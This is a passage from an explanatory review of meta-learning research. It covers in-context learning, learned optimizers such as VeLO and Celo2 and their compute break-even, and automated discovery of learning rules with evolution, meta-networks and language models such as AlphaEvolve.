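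The arrangement is close to RL², but the outer loop's feedback comes from prediction instead of reward, and no one selected the tasks. The network is also usually a transformer, which doesn't have to compress its past into a fixed amount of activity. It uses a mechanism called attention to compare the current item with all the earlier ones and adds up information from them, giving the closest matches the most weight.

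Attention can carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose the examples are pairs (*x*, *y*), the model has to predict *y* for a new input *x*_q, and the learner fits a line *y* = *wx* starting from *w* = 0. One gradient step on the squared error gives

$$w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \text{so the prediction is} \qquad \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q).$$

The second sum is a simple form of attention. It compares the new input with each old input and uses the result to weight each old answer. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), η = 0.2 and a new input of 3, both calculations give 6. A transformer can therefore learn the slope of a line from the prompt without changing its weights.

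*Beyond the Black Box* describes several studies that choose a transformer's weights by hand so that it runs a known algorithm. This proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. One of the studies found that if each position can see only earlier text, as in real language models, the transformer runs a form of gradient descent that takes examples one at a time with steps that never shrink, so it may never settle on the best answer. According to the survey, how in-context learning works is an open question.

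Some evidence suggests that models recall more than they learn. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) cites an experiment by Min and colleagues, who replaced the answers in the prompt's examples with random ones and found that performance on certain text tasks hardly changed. A model learning the task from those answers should have done much worse. The models more likely used the examples to identify which familiar task the user wanted, much as the slot-machine agent may only work out which familiar machines it faces.

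Recall can't explain every case. The same paper cites evidence that language models find patterns between inputs and outputs in domains outside their training data, where they have no stored answer to recall. The two findings are compatible if a model uses what it already knows when it can and fits the examples otherwise. If so, "learning algorithm" fairly describes how a model handles an unfamiliar rule but is misleading for tasks covered in training. The best tests use arbitrary rules, so a model can succeed only by using the examples.

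The answer also depends on how in-context learning is defined. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines it as any ability to adapt to a given context, whatever the network's design or training goal. By that definition, RL² learns in context, and so does an animal that learns within a session through its brain's ongoing activity.

### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, introduced in 2023, combines the approach of RL² with a large transformer. Hoppmann and Scholz treat it as the culmination of the work that began with MAML and RL². The agent acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world that can generate a vast number of tasks for one or more players. It gets one to six episodes to improve at each task while its weights stay fixed.

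The agent's developers put much of their effort into choosing the tasks. It learns little from tasks that are too easy or too hard, so an automatic curriculum selects tasks at the edge of the agent's current ability. One version keeps a task if the agent's results are neither very good nor very bad, and if an agent that does nothing would score poorly. Another returns more often to tasks on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score. Both led to better results than picking tasks at random.

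Making the agent larger helped only under certain conditions. An agent with 256 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch. The larger agent did far better than both of these when a smaller trained agent guided the early part of its training. Larger networks and longer memories improved performance, especially when the number of tasks also grew, but with too few tasks the agent overfitted to them.

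The resulting agent adapts to new XLand tasks about as quickly as people do, according to Hoppmann and Scholz. It can improve after a single expert demonstration, and several copies of it divide the work in group tasks. Some tasks are too hard for both the agent and human players. These results are much stronger evidence of trained learning than Miconi's 16 tasks provide, because the range of problems is much wider. However, all the tasks come from one simulated world, and the agent requires every observation to have the same format. To use it in a world that looks different, engineers would have to replace the part of the network that processes observations.

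## What does a learned optimizer cost, and does it work on new problems?

An optimizer uses gradients to update a model's weights. A learned optimizer does this with a small neural network instead of a hand-written formula. An outer loop meta-trains that network by scoring how well it trains other networks. In the comparison with biology, the small network corresponds to the genes that control how synapses change.

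Meta-training is worthwhile only if the learned rule also works on problems outside meta-training, an ability researchers call meta-generalization. A rule can handle one kind of change, such as a new type of task, a larger model or a longer training run, and still fail on another.

### What the network replaces

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, is the best-known hand-written optimizer. For each parameter θ with gradient *g*, it updates two running averages and then moves the parameter:

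$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

*m* tracks the recent gradient, *v* tracks its typical squared size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formulas omit a correction for the first few steps. Dividing by √*v* makes the steps about as large for a parameter with consistently small gradients as for one with consistently large gradients. Engineers normally tune only the learning rate η.

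A learned optimizer keeps similar averages but hands them to a network. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, list 39 inputs per parameter for one standard design. They include the gradient, the parameter's current value, gradient averages over roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and the typical gradient size in the parameter's row and column of its weight matrix. Another 11 inputs indicate how many steps have passed. The network returns a direction *d* and a magnitude *q*, and the parameter moves by

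$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - 0.001\, d\, e^{0.001 q}.$$

One group of inputs is *m*/√*v*, Adam's step before the learning rate scales it. A learned optimizer could therefore come close to Adam by outputting one of these inputs and ignoring the rest. People choose the inputs, and the outer loop only learns how to combine them.

A learned optimizer applies the same network to each parameter separately, so a rule learned by training tiny models can run on a model of any size. But the network runs once per parameter at every step, so it has to be very small, typically with about 200 parameters of its own.

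The idea of a learned optimizer goes back at least to 1992, when Samy Bengio and colleagues searched for a synaptic learning rule. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues revived it in 2016 with *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, using an LSTM as the optimizer and meta-training it by differentiating through the inner loop. According to Huang and colleagues, the LSTM trained small networks to a lower error than Adam did. Later versions improved, but in *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) say that few people adopted them because they often failed outside their meta-training tasks and took too much computation to meta-train.

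### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to solve the generalization problem with scale. Their optimizer has two levels. At the lower level, a tiny network updates individual parameters. At the upper level, a 512-unit LSTM runs once per tensor, a block of weights such as the connections between two layers. The LSTM adds little computation because a model has far fewer tensors than parameters. It receives summary statistics about the tensor, the recent course of the error and the fraction of training remaining. It uses these to set the tiny network's weights, so that network can behave differently in each layer and at each stage of training.

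Metz and colleagues wrote a program that generates meta-training tasks from nine families, including image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers, with the size, dataset and other details chosen at random. Each meta-training update used 10,000 to 40,000 of these tasks. The outer loop used an evolution strategy and scored each completed training run by its final error, which avoided short-horizon bias. Meta-training used between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that this is around ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

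Metz and colleagues then tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each of which takes less than an hour on one chip. VeLO ran once on each task, with no tuning. On every task it reached a lower training error than Adam with a tuned learning rate. Adam needed more than four times as many steps to match it on about half of the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14%. VeLO also beat another optimizer on more than 85% of the tasks, even though that optimizer was tried with 1,000 settings on each task.

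These comparisons count steps, but each VeLO step takes longer because its calculation for each parameter takes about 50 times as long as Adam's. This matters less when each step uses more data, because the gradient calculation takes longer while the optimizer's work stays the same. Metz and colleagues found that the overhead ranged from minimal to "2x the cost of training", and estimated that it would be about 2% for PaLM, a very large Google language model.

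The 83 tasks also resembled those in meta-training. Metz and colleagues reported failures when they moved further away:

- **Larger models.** VeLO fell behind tuned optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-written optimizer that received a quarter as much data per step. Very few meta-training tasks were even 5% as large as 500 million parameters.
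- **Longer runs.** Meta-training runs lasted up to 200,000 steps. When VeLO trained a network to predict the properties of materials, it was far better than the tuned baseline for up to about 150,000 steps. Runs of 200,000 steps or more ended with worse results than VeLO's own shorter runs.
- **Different tasks.** In a simulation of a four-legged robot, VeLO trained a controller that walked, but less well than one trained with Adam. With another training method the robot only learned to stand still.
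- **Different starting points.** VeLO had always started from random weights in meta-training. When Metz and colleagues used it to continue training a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the error jumped at once. This is a serious limitation for developers who adapt existing models.

VeLO's extra computation would therefore matter least on very large models, where it doesn't work well.

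### An independent test

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five hand-written optimizers, all with default settings. They used four tasks from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry group that publishes standard AI tests: classifying photographs, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans and predicting properties of molecules. Metz and colleagues had already reported that VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six MLCommons tasks.

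Rezk and colleagues first disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. VeLO must be given the number of training steps in advance. When they gave it the full number, it reached the target training error on the molecule task but not on the advertising task. When they gave it 75% of that number, the results were reversed. A user would have to try both settings, which is a form of tuning.

VeLO's solutions weren't consistently better either. After a fixed number of steps, it had the lowest training error only on the molecule task, and its training error on photographs was more than twice Adam's. On new data, it did best of the six optimizers on photographs and worst on molecules.

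Rezk and colleagues measured how long each optimizer took to reach a set target. A score of 1 means an optimizer was the fastest on every task.

| Optimizer | Speed score, training data | Speed score, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW (a variant of Adam) | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam (another variant) | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, given 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.74 |
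| Gradient descent with momentum (two versions) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

VeLO did poorly on training error, the quantity it was meta-trained to reduce, and lost to a version of Adam not tuned for the task. On new data, however, it was the fastest overall and reached the target on three of the four tasks, more than any other optimizer. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several of the tasks are prone to overfitting, so an optimizer that reduces training error less thoroughly does better on new data. If so, VeLO's success is partly accidental, and stopping training early with an optimizer that needs less compute might achieve the same.

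Four tasks are a small sample, but the results are compatible with those of Metz and colleagues if VeLO is excellent on tasks like its meta-training tasks and ordinary elsewhere. That would be a poor result for 2.9 million chip-hours, because the best solutions to the meta-training tasks are useless.

### Celo2

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer, Celo2, in 4.5 GPU-hours. VeLO used about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, although the two kinds of chip aren't directly comparable. An earlier version, Celo, took 24 GPU-hours to meta-train but didn't generalize to large tasks.

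Celo2's meta-training used only four tasks, in which small networks learned to classify handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and photographs of objects, all shrunk to 8×8 pixels. Runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps. The outer loop used persistent evolution strategies to update the optimizer every 50 steps.

Moudgil and colleagues attribute the generalization mainly to normalization. A network that outputs raw steps can fail on new problems because steps of the right size for a tiny image classifier may be far too large or too small for a language model. The learning rate in the first section's example had the same problem when it made the error explode on a steeper task. To avoid this, Celo2 rescales the steps for each weight matrix until their root-mean-square size is 1, so raw outputs of (0.003, 0.004) and (3, 4) both become (0.85, 1.13). The network determines only how the steps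 compare with one another, and an engineer sets their overall size with an ordinary learning rate.

Moudgil and colleagues tested this choice on a language model with 30 million parameters. Its loss (the error on new text) was 3.81 with normalization and 3.96 without it. Normalizing the steps only after meta-training did not help, so the optimizer has to learn with normalization in place. Task augmentation mattered more, as the loss without it was 4.42. This technique multiplies each meta-training network's starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so that the optimizer has to work at very different scales.

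The finished optimizer worked on problems far outside its meta-training:

- **Language models.** Celo2 trained models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. On the largest, which is about a million times the size of a meta-training network, it reached a lower loss than VeLO and a tuned AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.
- **Images.** Moudgil and colleagues trained a transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for 50,000 steps. That is 25 times the longest run in meta-training. Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, and also beat AdamW.
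- **Reinforcement learning.** On three Atari video games Celo2 did about as well as a tuned AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score.

Celo2 thus generalized to larger models, longer runs and different tasks with a tiny fraction of VeLO's meta-training, though the two optimizers don't do the same job.

### What Celo2 leaves to people

VeLO sets its own step sizes, and during meta-training it developed a warm-up at the start of a run and a decay towards the end without anyone programming them. With Celo2, the engineer has to supply the learning rate and its schedule. In the language tests, Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates and three strengths of weight decay (shrinking the weights, as AdamW also does), and used a standard schedule to raise and lower the rate during each run. The best rate was 0.00046 for the smallest language model and 0.00002 for the largest,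 a 23-fold difference. AdamW's best rate varied even more, about a hundredfold. Celo2 therefore generalizes across model sizes only when someone retunes it for each size.

Celo2 also borrows parts from hand-written optimizers. It uses Adam for some parameters, such as the tables that represent words. For the weight matrices it uses orthogonalization, a step from Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024. An update to a weight matrix often changes the layer strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in others. Orthogonalization evens out these changes, so the weaker directions have more influence. This makes training with Celo2 take about 1.3 times as long as with Adam. Celo2-base, a version without the borrowed parts, runs as fast as Adam and was stable on the 124-million-parameter language model, but it reached a higher loss than the full Celo2.

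On that model, Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differs only in orthogonalizing the output of the learned network instead of a plain running average of the gradient. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but by the end the learned network had made almost no difference, with final losses of 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Part of Celo2's lead over AdamW therefore probably comes from orthogonalization, which people invented.

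The 4.5 GPU-hours cover a single meta-training run. Moudgil and colleagues also compared about a dozen alternative designs and kept those that gave the lowest loss on the 30-million-parameter language model. This search was itself an outer loop, run by people. It added little computation, perhaps 60 GPU-hours of meta-training plus the language-model runs. But because the designs were chosen using a language task, the language results are a weaker test of generalization than they first appear, even though meta-training used images.

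### Meta-training for longer runs

Celo2's meta-training runs lasted at most 2,000 steps, while large models train for tens of thousands of steps or more. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual procedure makes this mismatch worse than necessary. Every run starts from random weights, so the outer loop keeps training the optimizer on the early steps, which it soon handles well, and rarely reaches the later steps where the optimizer fails.

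The ELO method saves a network's state when its loss is lowest in a run, just before training stalls or goes wrong. The next run starts from that saved state with a probability of 80%, and otherwise from random weights. Repeated restarts can carry a network much further than 2,000 steps. In one experiment, the furthest step reached was 5,153 with a restart probability of 10%, and 91,221 with 90%.

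Restarting this often made meta-training unstable, because the optimizer repeatedly worked on the hardest parts of a run while it was still poor. Huang and colleagues therefore added a hand-written optimizer as a teacher. At first the teacher makes all the updates, and the learned optimizer is scored on how closely its proposed steps match the teacher's in direction and size. Control then passes gradually to the learned optimizer, and its score comes to depend only on how well the network trains, so it can end up better than its teacher. Adam was the best teacher for a plain per-parameter network, and Muon was best for Celo2.

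Huang and colleagues tested the resulting optimizers on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of new photographs that two kinds of network classified correctly:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Plain per-parameter network | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| Plain per-parameter network with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

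The plain network improved greatly, which suggests that its earlier meta-training caused much of its weakness. Celo2, which normalization had already made stable, gained less than one percentage point. Huang and colleagues also provide a second test of Celo2, though one member of the team had worked on it. Celo2 beat AdamW on the transformer and tied with it on ResNet-50, an older design.

Celo2 with ELO reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better on the model with 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-written ones. The way they chose ELO's settings may contribute to this. They picked the 80% restart probability because it worked best on the 124-million-parameter model, and chose the teachers by results on the 30-million-parameter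 one, so ELO beat Muon only on the two models that had guided its design. Three models are too few to establish the cause, but this pattern is what we would expect if the researchers, acting as an outer loop, had overfit ELO's design to the two smaller models.

Meta-training took 6 hours 25 minutes on one GPU, compared with 5 hours 11 minutes for Celo2 on the same hardware.

### Reweighting past gradients

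Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, reduced meta-training further, to 0.87 GPU-hours. Their optimizer makes one set of decisions for each group of up to 256 parameters. It stores averages of past gradients over separate periods, such as the latest step, the two steps before that and the four before those. A network with 37,389 parameters then sets each average's weight in the next update. Adam always gives older gradients less weight, but this optimizer can change the balance during training.

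Meta-training used four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each, in runs of 160 steps. Choi and colleagues then applied the optimizer without further adjustment to much longer runs on different tasks. On a tiny version of the language model BERT, it reached a loss of 3.46 after 100,000 steps, compared with 3.81 for Adam. On a tiny GPT model, its loss was 4.25 and Adam's was 4.27. On nine tasks that involved classifying the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, its average accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 73.8% for Adam.

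Choi and colleagues ran the hand-written optimizers in these tests with default settings and no learning-rate schedule, to find out how well each optimizer works without tuning. The results therefore can't show whether the learned optimizer would beat a well-tuned Adam. Even plain gradient descent with momentum came close to the learned optimizer on some tasks, and on an image task it had a higher accuracy by one of the two measures used.

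The language results also depended on using Adam to update the tables that represent words, which hold roughly nine-tenths of the parameters in models this small. When the learned optimizer updated everything, it did worse than Adam on both models. Each step then took 1.135 times as long as with Adam on BERT and 2.336 times as long on GPT, and the optimizer used more than eight times as much memory as Adam. An improvement of 0.02 in loss on the GPT model hardly justifies this, since Adam could take more than twice as many steps in the same time.

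### When does meta-training pay for itself?

The calculation needs three numbers. Let *M* be the chip-hours spent on meta-training. Suppose the learned optimizer needs a fraction *f* of the usual number of steps to reach the same result, and each step takes *c* times as long. Training that would have used *B* chip-hours now uses *fcB*. Meta-training therefore pays for itself when

$$B > \frac{M}{1 - fc}.$$

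If *fc* is 1 or more, it never does, no matter how little meta-training used.

| Case | *M* (chip-hours) | *fc* | Ordinary training needed to break even (chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO, with a quarter of the steps, each taking twice as long | 2.9 million | 0.50 | 5.8 million |
| VeLO, on photographs in Rezk and colleagues' test | 2.9 million | 0.925 | 39 million |
| Celo2, if it saves 1% of training time | 4.5 | 0.99 | 450 |
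| Celo2, with 20% fewer steps than Adam, each taking 1.3 times as long | 4.5 | 1.04 | never |

The first row takes VeLO's results on the better half of its own 83 tasks at face value. The second uses the time to reach the target on new photographs. VeLO, given 75% of the steps, took 58,713 seconds, and the fastest hand-written optimizer took 63,502. VeLO therefore saves about 2.7 GPU-hours per run and would need about 1.1 million such runs to break even, if a TPU-hour and a GPU-hour are equivalent. It would never break even on training error, because Adam was faster.

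VeLO looks better if it also removes the need for tuning. Metz and colleagues gave Adam 15 trials to find a learning rate for each of the 83 tasks. For a task that takes an hour, VeLO would save about 14.5 chip-hours and break even after about 200,000 such tasks. The saving applies mainly to small models, because nobody trains a very large model 15 times to find its learning rate. The saving would also shrink if users had to try several values for the number of steps, as Rezk and colleagues found.

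For Celo2, *M* is so small that it hardly matters, and the result depends almost entirely on *fc*. Even if a hundred failed designs had preceded the final one, a saving of 1% would make up for them after about 45,000 GPU-hours of training. Celo2's steps are slower than Adam's, so it has to reach the same loss in at least 23% fewer steps to break even. Its step times should be similar to those of Muon, which also orthogonalizes its updates, but the final losses on the 124-million-parameter model were similar too. Neither optimizer removes the need to tune the learning rate, so Celo2 saves no compute there either.

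The largest possible savings are in training runs that use millions of chip-hours. A 1% saving on a run of one million GPU-hours would be 10,000 GPU-hours, enough to repeat Celo2's meta-training more than 2,000 times. So far, the evidence that learned optimizers help at that scale is weak. Muon did best in the only one of these tests that included it, at 1.3 billion parameters, and models that use millions of chip-hours are much larger. Huang and colleagues believe that meta-training on larger tasks is crucial for broader generalization, but they lacked the computation to try it. A normalized optimizer could be meta-trained on a much wider range of tasks than Celo2, which took 4.5 GPU-hours, and still use far less computation than VeLO, which took 2.9 million chip-hours. Even if its meta-training used thousands of times as much computation as Celo2's, a single large training run could recover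 it, provided that the optimizer beat Muon at that scale.

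## Can automated search find better learning algorithms than people have?

A learned optimizer replaces only one part of a learning algorithm, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. People still choose the loss function, the formula whose value training reduces, so they decide what the gradients point towards. An outer loop can search for the loss function too, or for the whole algorithm. Researchers do this in three main ways:

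| Method | What the outer loop searches | What guides it | What it costs | Can people read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolve programs | Formulas or code built from simple operations | A score for each candidate | Tens of thousands of candidates, each of which has to train an agent | Yes |
| Train a network to be the rule | The network's weights | A gradient, or scores for many altered copies | Long learning runs by many agents | Hardly |
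| Ask a language model for code | Changes to an existing program | A score for each candidate, which goes into later prompts | Tens to thousands of candidates | Yes, though the code can be convoluted |

Trained networks and language models have both produced algorithms that beat the best hand-designed ones on some benchmarks. But when Epoch AI asked AI agents in 2026 to invent a training method for language models, their methods fell far short of one that people had recently published.

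### Evolving programs

In AutoML-Zero (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved complete learning programs from basic mathematical operations. Starting from empty programs, evolution rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, a method people had used for decades.

Co-Reyes and Miao (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe a narrower search, for loss functions in reinforcement learning. Their main point of comparison was DQN, an algorithm that DeepMind had used to learn Atari games. DQN's network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. It learns by comparing each estimate with a slightly later one:

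$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here *r* is the reward that follows the action, *s*′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count less. Temporal-difference learning uses the gap δ to update an agent after every step instead of waiting for the end of the game. DQN's loss function is δ².

The Google team represented each candidate loss function as a graph that connects inputs, such as the reward, through operations, such as addition. A population of about 300 candidates evolved through random mutations to these graphs. Each candidate first had to train an agent on an easy task, such as balancing a pole. Candidates that failed got a score of zero, and the others went on to harder tasks. The search also skipped any loss function that did the same thing as an earlier one. Good candidates appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations,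 which took about three days on ordinary processors because the tasks were simple.

When the search started from scratch, it rediscovered temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton had set out in 1988. This is good evidence that evolution can reach an important idea without help, but people already had the idea. The improvements came when the search started from DQN. One of the resulting loss functions, DQNReg, adds a small penalty:

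$$L = \delta^2 + k\,Q(s,a)$$

The penalty counteracts a well-known fault in DQN, which takes the highest of several noisy estimates and so tends to overestimate rewards. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 at random, the higher estimate is 0.5 on average. With the penalty, the loss is lowest when *Q* is *k*/2 below its target. Later targets build on these lower estimates, so the shortfall can grow to *k*/(2(1 − γ)), which is 5 points of reward if *k* = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Agents trained with DQNReg did underestimate their future rewards, and this worked better than overestimating them. In the Atari game RoadRunner, DQNReg scored 65,516 and DQN scored 39,544, although evolution had used no games with images. DQNReg also had the highest score of the four algorithms tested on three other Atari games, though four games are a small sample.

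Because DQNReg is a short formula, researchers can work out why it helps and add the same penalty to other algorithms.

### Training a network to be the rule

A neural network can represent learning rules that would be hard to write as a formula, and an outer loop can train the network by gradient descent. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues trained such a network on toy environments, and the resulting rule could train agents to play Atari games reasonably well. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) scaled up the approach at Google DeepMind in a system called DiscoRL.

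In DQN, people decided that the network should predict future reward. A DiscoRL agent outputs a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and also some predictions that have no preset meaning. A second network, the meta-network, determines what the agent should learn to predict. The search repeats these steps:

1. Hundreds of agents each interact with their own environment.
2. The meta-network takes in each agent's predictions and rewards, and defines the loss function for that agent. All the agents share one meta-network. It starts with random weights, so the first learning rule is random too.
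3. Each agent updates its policy and predictions by gradient descent on this loss.
4. The system estimates how well the updated agents perform and calculates the meta-gradient, which indicates how a change in the meta-network's weights would have changed that performance.
5. The meta-network's weights move in the direction that improves performance.

In a simplified form with one update per agent, where θ*ᵢ* stands for the weights of agent *i*, φ for those of the meta-network and *J* for an agent's expected reward, this is

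$$\theta_i' = \theta_i - \eta \nabla_\theta L_\varphi(\theta_i), \qquad \varphi \leftarrow \varphi + \beta \sum_i \nabla_\varphi J_i(\theta_i').$$

MAML uses nearly the same calculation, but its φ is a set of starting weights. In DiscoRL, φ is the learning rule, and the system discards the agents after the search. New agents learn from scratch with the finished rule, so they inherit a way of learning but no skills.

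Differentiating through so many agents' learning takes a great deal of memory, so the DiscoRL team relied partly on Kemaev and colleagues' memory-saving method.

The first version, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the DiscoRL article in *Nature*, it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Testing on the games used in the search favors Disco57, but less than it might seem, because researchers have also spent years refining hand-designed rules on Atari games.

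The tests on new environments are more informative. Oh and colleagues used Disco57, without further meta-training, to train agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a 3D world. They then added these environments to the search, for a total of 103, and produced Disco103. They also tested both versions on three games that neither search had included: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Across the benchmarks, DiscoRL outperformed or was competitive with the best existing algorithms, and its performance rose with the number and variety of environments in the search. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used in the search, a kind of change under which VeLO failed. All of these environments are games, however, so the results don't show how well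 the rule would train a language model.

People can't read the rule from the meta-network's weights, but they can study what it does. The agents' predictions tracked upcoming events, such as large rewards and moments when the policy would become less certain. DeepMind has released the weights of Disco103, so other researchers can use the rule without repeating the search.

### Asking a language model for code

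Evolutionary search wastes most of its candidates because it changes programs at random. A language model trained on existing code can propose changes that are more likely to make sense. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines evolutionary search with a language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system's loop as mimicking natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the user the fitness function.

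To use AlphaEvolve, the user provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve then picks an earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt with other successful programs and their scores. A language model writes a set of edits, and the system applies them, scores the new program, and adds it to the database. The system discards weak candidates after small tests that take little computation. Novikov and colleagues found that thousands of model outputs were enough, whereas FunSearch, their previous system, had needed millions. This let them spend about 100 hours of computation testing each candidate.

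AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. It also sped up a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google Cloud. Neither result is a better learning algorithm. The faster code doesn't change what Gemini learns. The matrix work came closer, since Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve designed many parts of the gradient-based procedure that found the new multiplication methods.

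In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for learning algorithms. One search began with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard method for learning poker and other games with hidden information. The program plays against itself for many rounds and keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the strategy it used. In the next round, it plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, it plays them 75%, 25% and 0% of the time. The final strategy is an average of the strategies from these rounds.

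AlphaEvolve could rewrite the three functions that accumulate the regrets, turn them into a strategy and average the strategies. It started from an improved version called CFR+. Each candidate ran for 1,000 rounds on each of four small games and was scored on exploitability, which measures how much players could gain by switching to the best reply to the final strategy. Li and colleagues then compared the result, VAD-CFR, with seven hand-designed algorithms on those four games and 14 others. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and was among the best three on the rest.

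Li and colleagues removed one component at a time to find out which ones mattered. Three were essential:

- VAD-CFR leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average. Without this delay, exploitability on the 14 new games was typically about 100 times higher.
- It forgets negative regrets much faster than positive ones. Without this difference, exploitability was about 12 times higher.
- It adjusts the strategy for what the next round is likely to bring. Without this step, exploitability was about 8 times higher.

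Other components were mostly fitted to the four games used in the search. Removing one that tracked how much the regrets fluctuated raised exploitability about sevenfold on those games but by only 7% on the new ones. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR, with just the three essential components. Its exploitability was typically about 24% lower than VAD-CFR's on new games, though six times higher on the four search games.

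The essential components are close to earlier human work. In round *t*, WOP-CFR multiplies each old regret by

$$\frac{t^{1.5}}{t^{1.5}+1} \text{ if it is positive}, \qquad \frac{t^{-0.1}}{t^{-0.1}+1} \text{ if it is negative.}$$

By round 100, it keeps 99.9% of a positive regret and 39% of a negative one. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Discounted CFR, published in 2019, has the same form and recommends exponents of 1.5 and 0, so it keeps 50% of a negative regret. This work was probably in the language model's training data. The search added a good combination of ideas and a more extreme setting.

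The 500-round delay may also be less general than it seems. It is exactly half the length of the runs in the search, and a run of 400 rounds would produce no average strategy. Li and colleagues measured every game after the same 1,000 rounds, so they tested new games but not new run lengths. Their results also come from a single AlphaEvolve search, and another search might find different components.

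A second search, on a method that learns by building up a population of strategies, found an algorithm competitive with the best hand-designed ones. Two of its features made it slightly worse on new games, however, and people again wrote a simpler version that did better on them. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models more freedom by evolving the entire update rule, without requiring temporal-difference learning or other familiar structures. The evolved rules were competitive across a varied set of tasks.

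### A direct comparison

These results come from different tasks, so they don't show which search method is better. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on the same tasks. It left out direct evolution of programs because that approach needs too many candidates. The 2023 search that produced the Lion optimizer tested 30,000 programs in one run, even though it started from hand-written optimizers. In reinforcement learning, every test also requires a simulated environment.

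Goldie and colleagues trained networks to replace parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly by evolution strategies. They also asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to write code for the same parts. It started from a hand-written algorithm, and each new prompt included the results of its earlier attempts. Searches of this kind typically test tens of candidates.

| Part to replace | Inputs | Language model's code compared with the trained network |
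|---|---|---|
| Penalty for changing the policy too much in one update | 7 | Worse on the tasks used in the search, better on new ones |
| Simple optimizer | 8 | Better on both |
| Optimizer with many extra inputs | about 20 | Failed |
| The same optimizer with a memory | about 20 | Better on new tasks, but almost identical to Adam |
| Complete update rule with a memory | 19 | No attempt, because there was no suitable algorithm to start from |

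The language model needed far fewer trials than the trained networks and wrote code that people could understand. But its strongest results on new tasks came from code that stayed close to the starting algorithm. In the first row, for example, the code resembled PPO, a popular algorithm that works on a wide range of tasks because of how people designed it. When the language model had to use many unfamiliar inputs, it often wrote code that didn't run, and Goldie and colleagues concluded that trained networks were practically the only option for rules with so many inputs.

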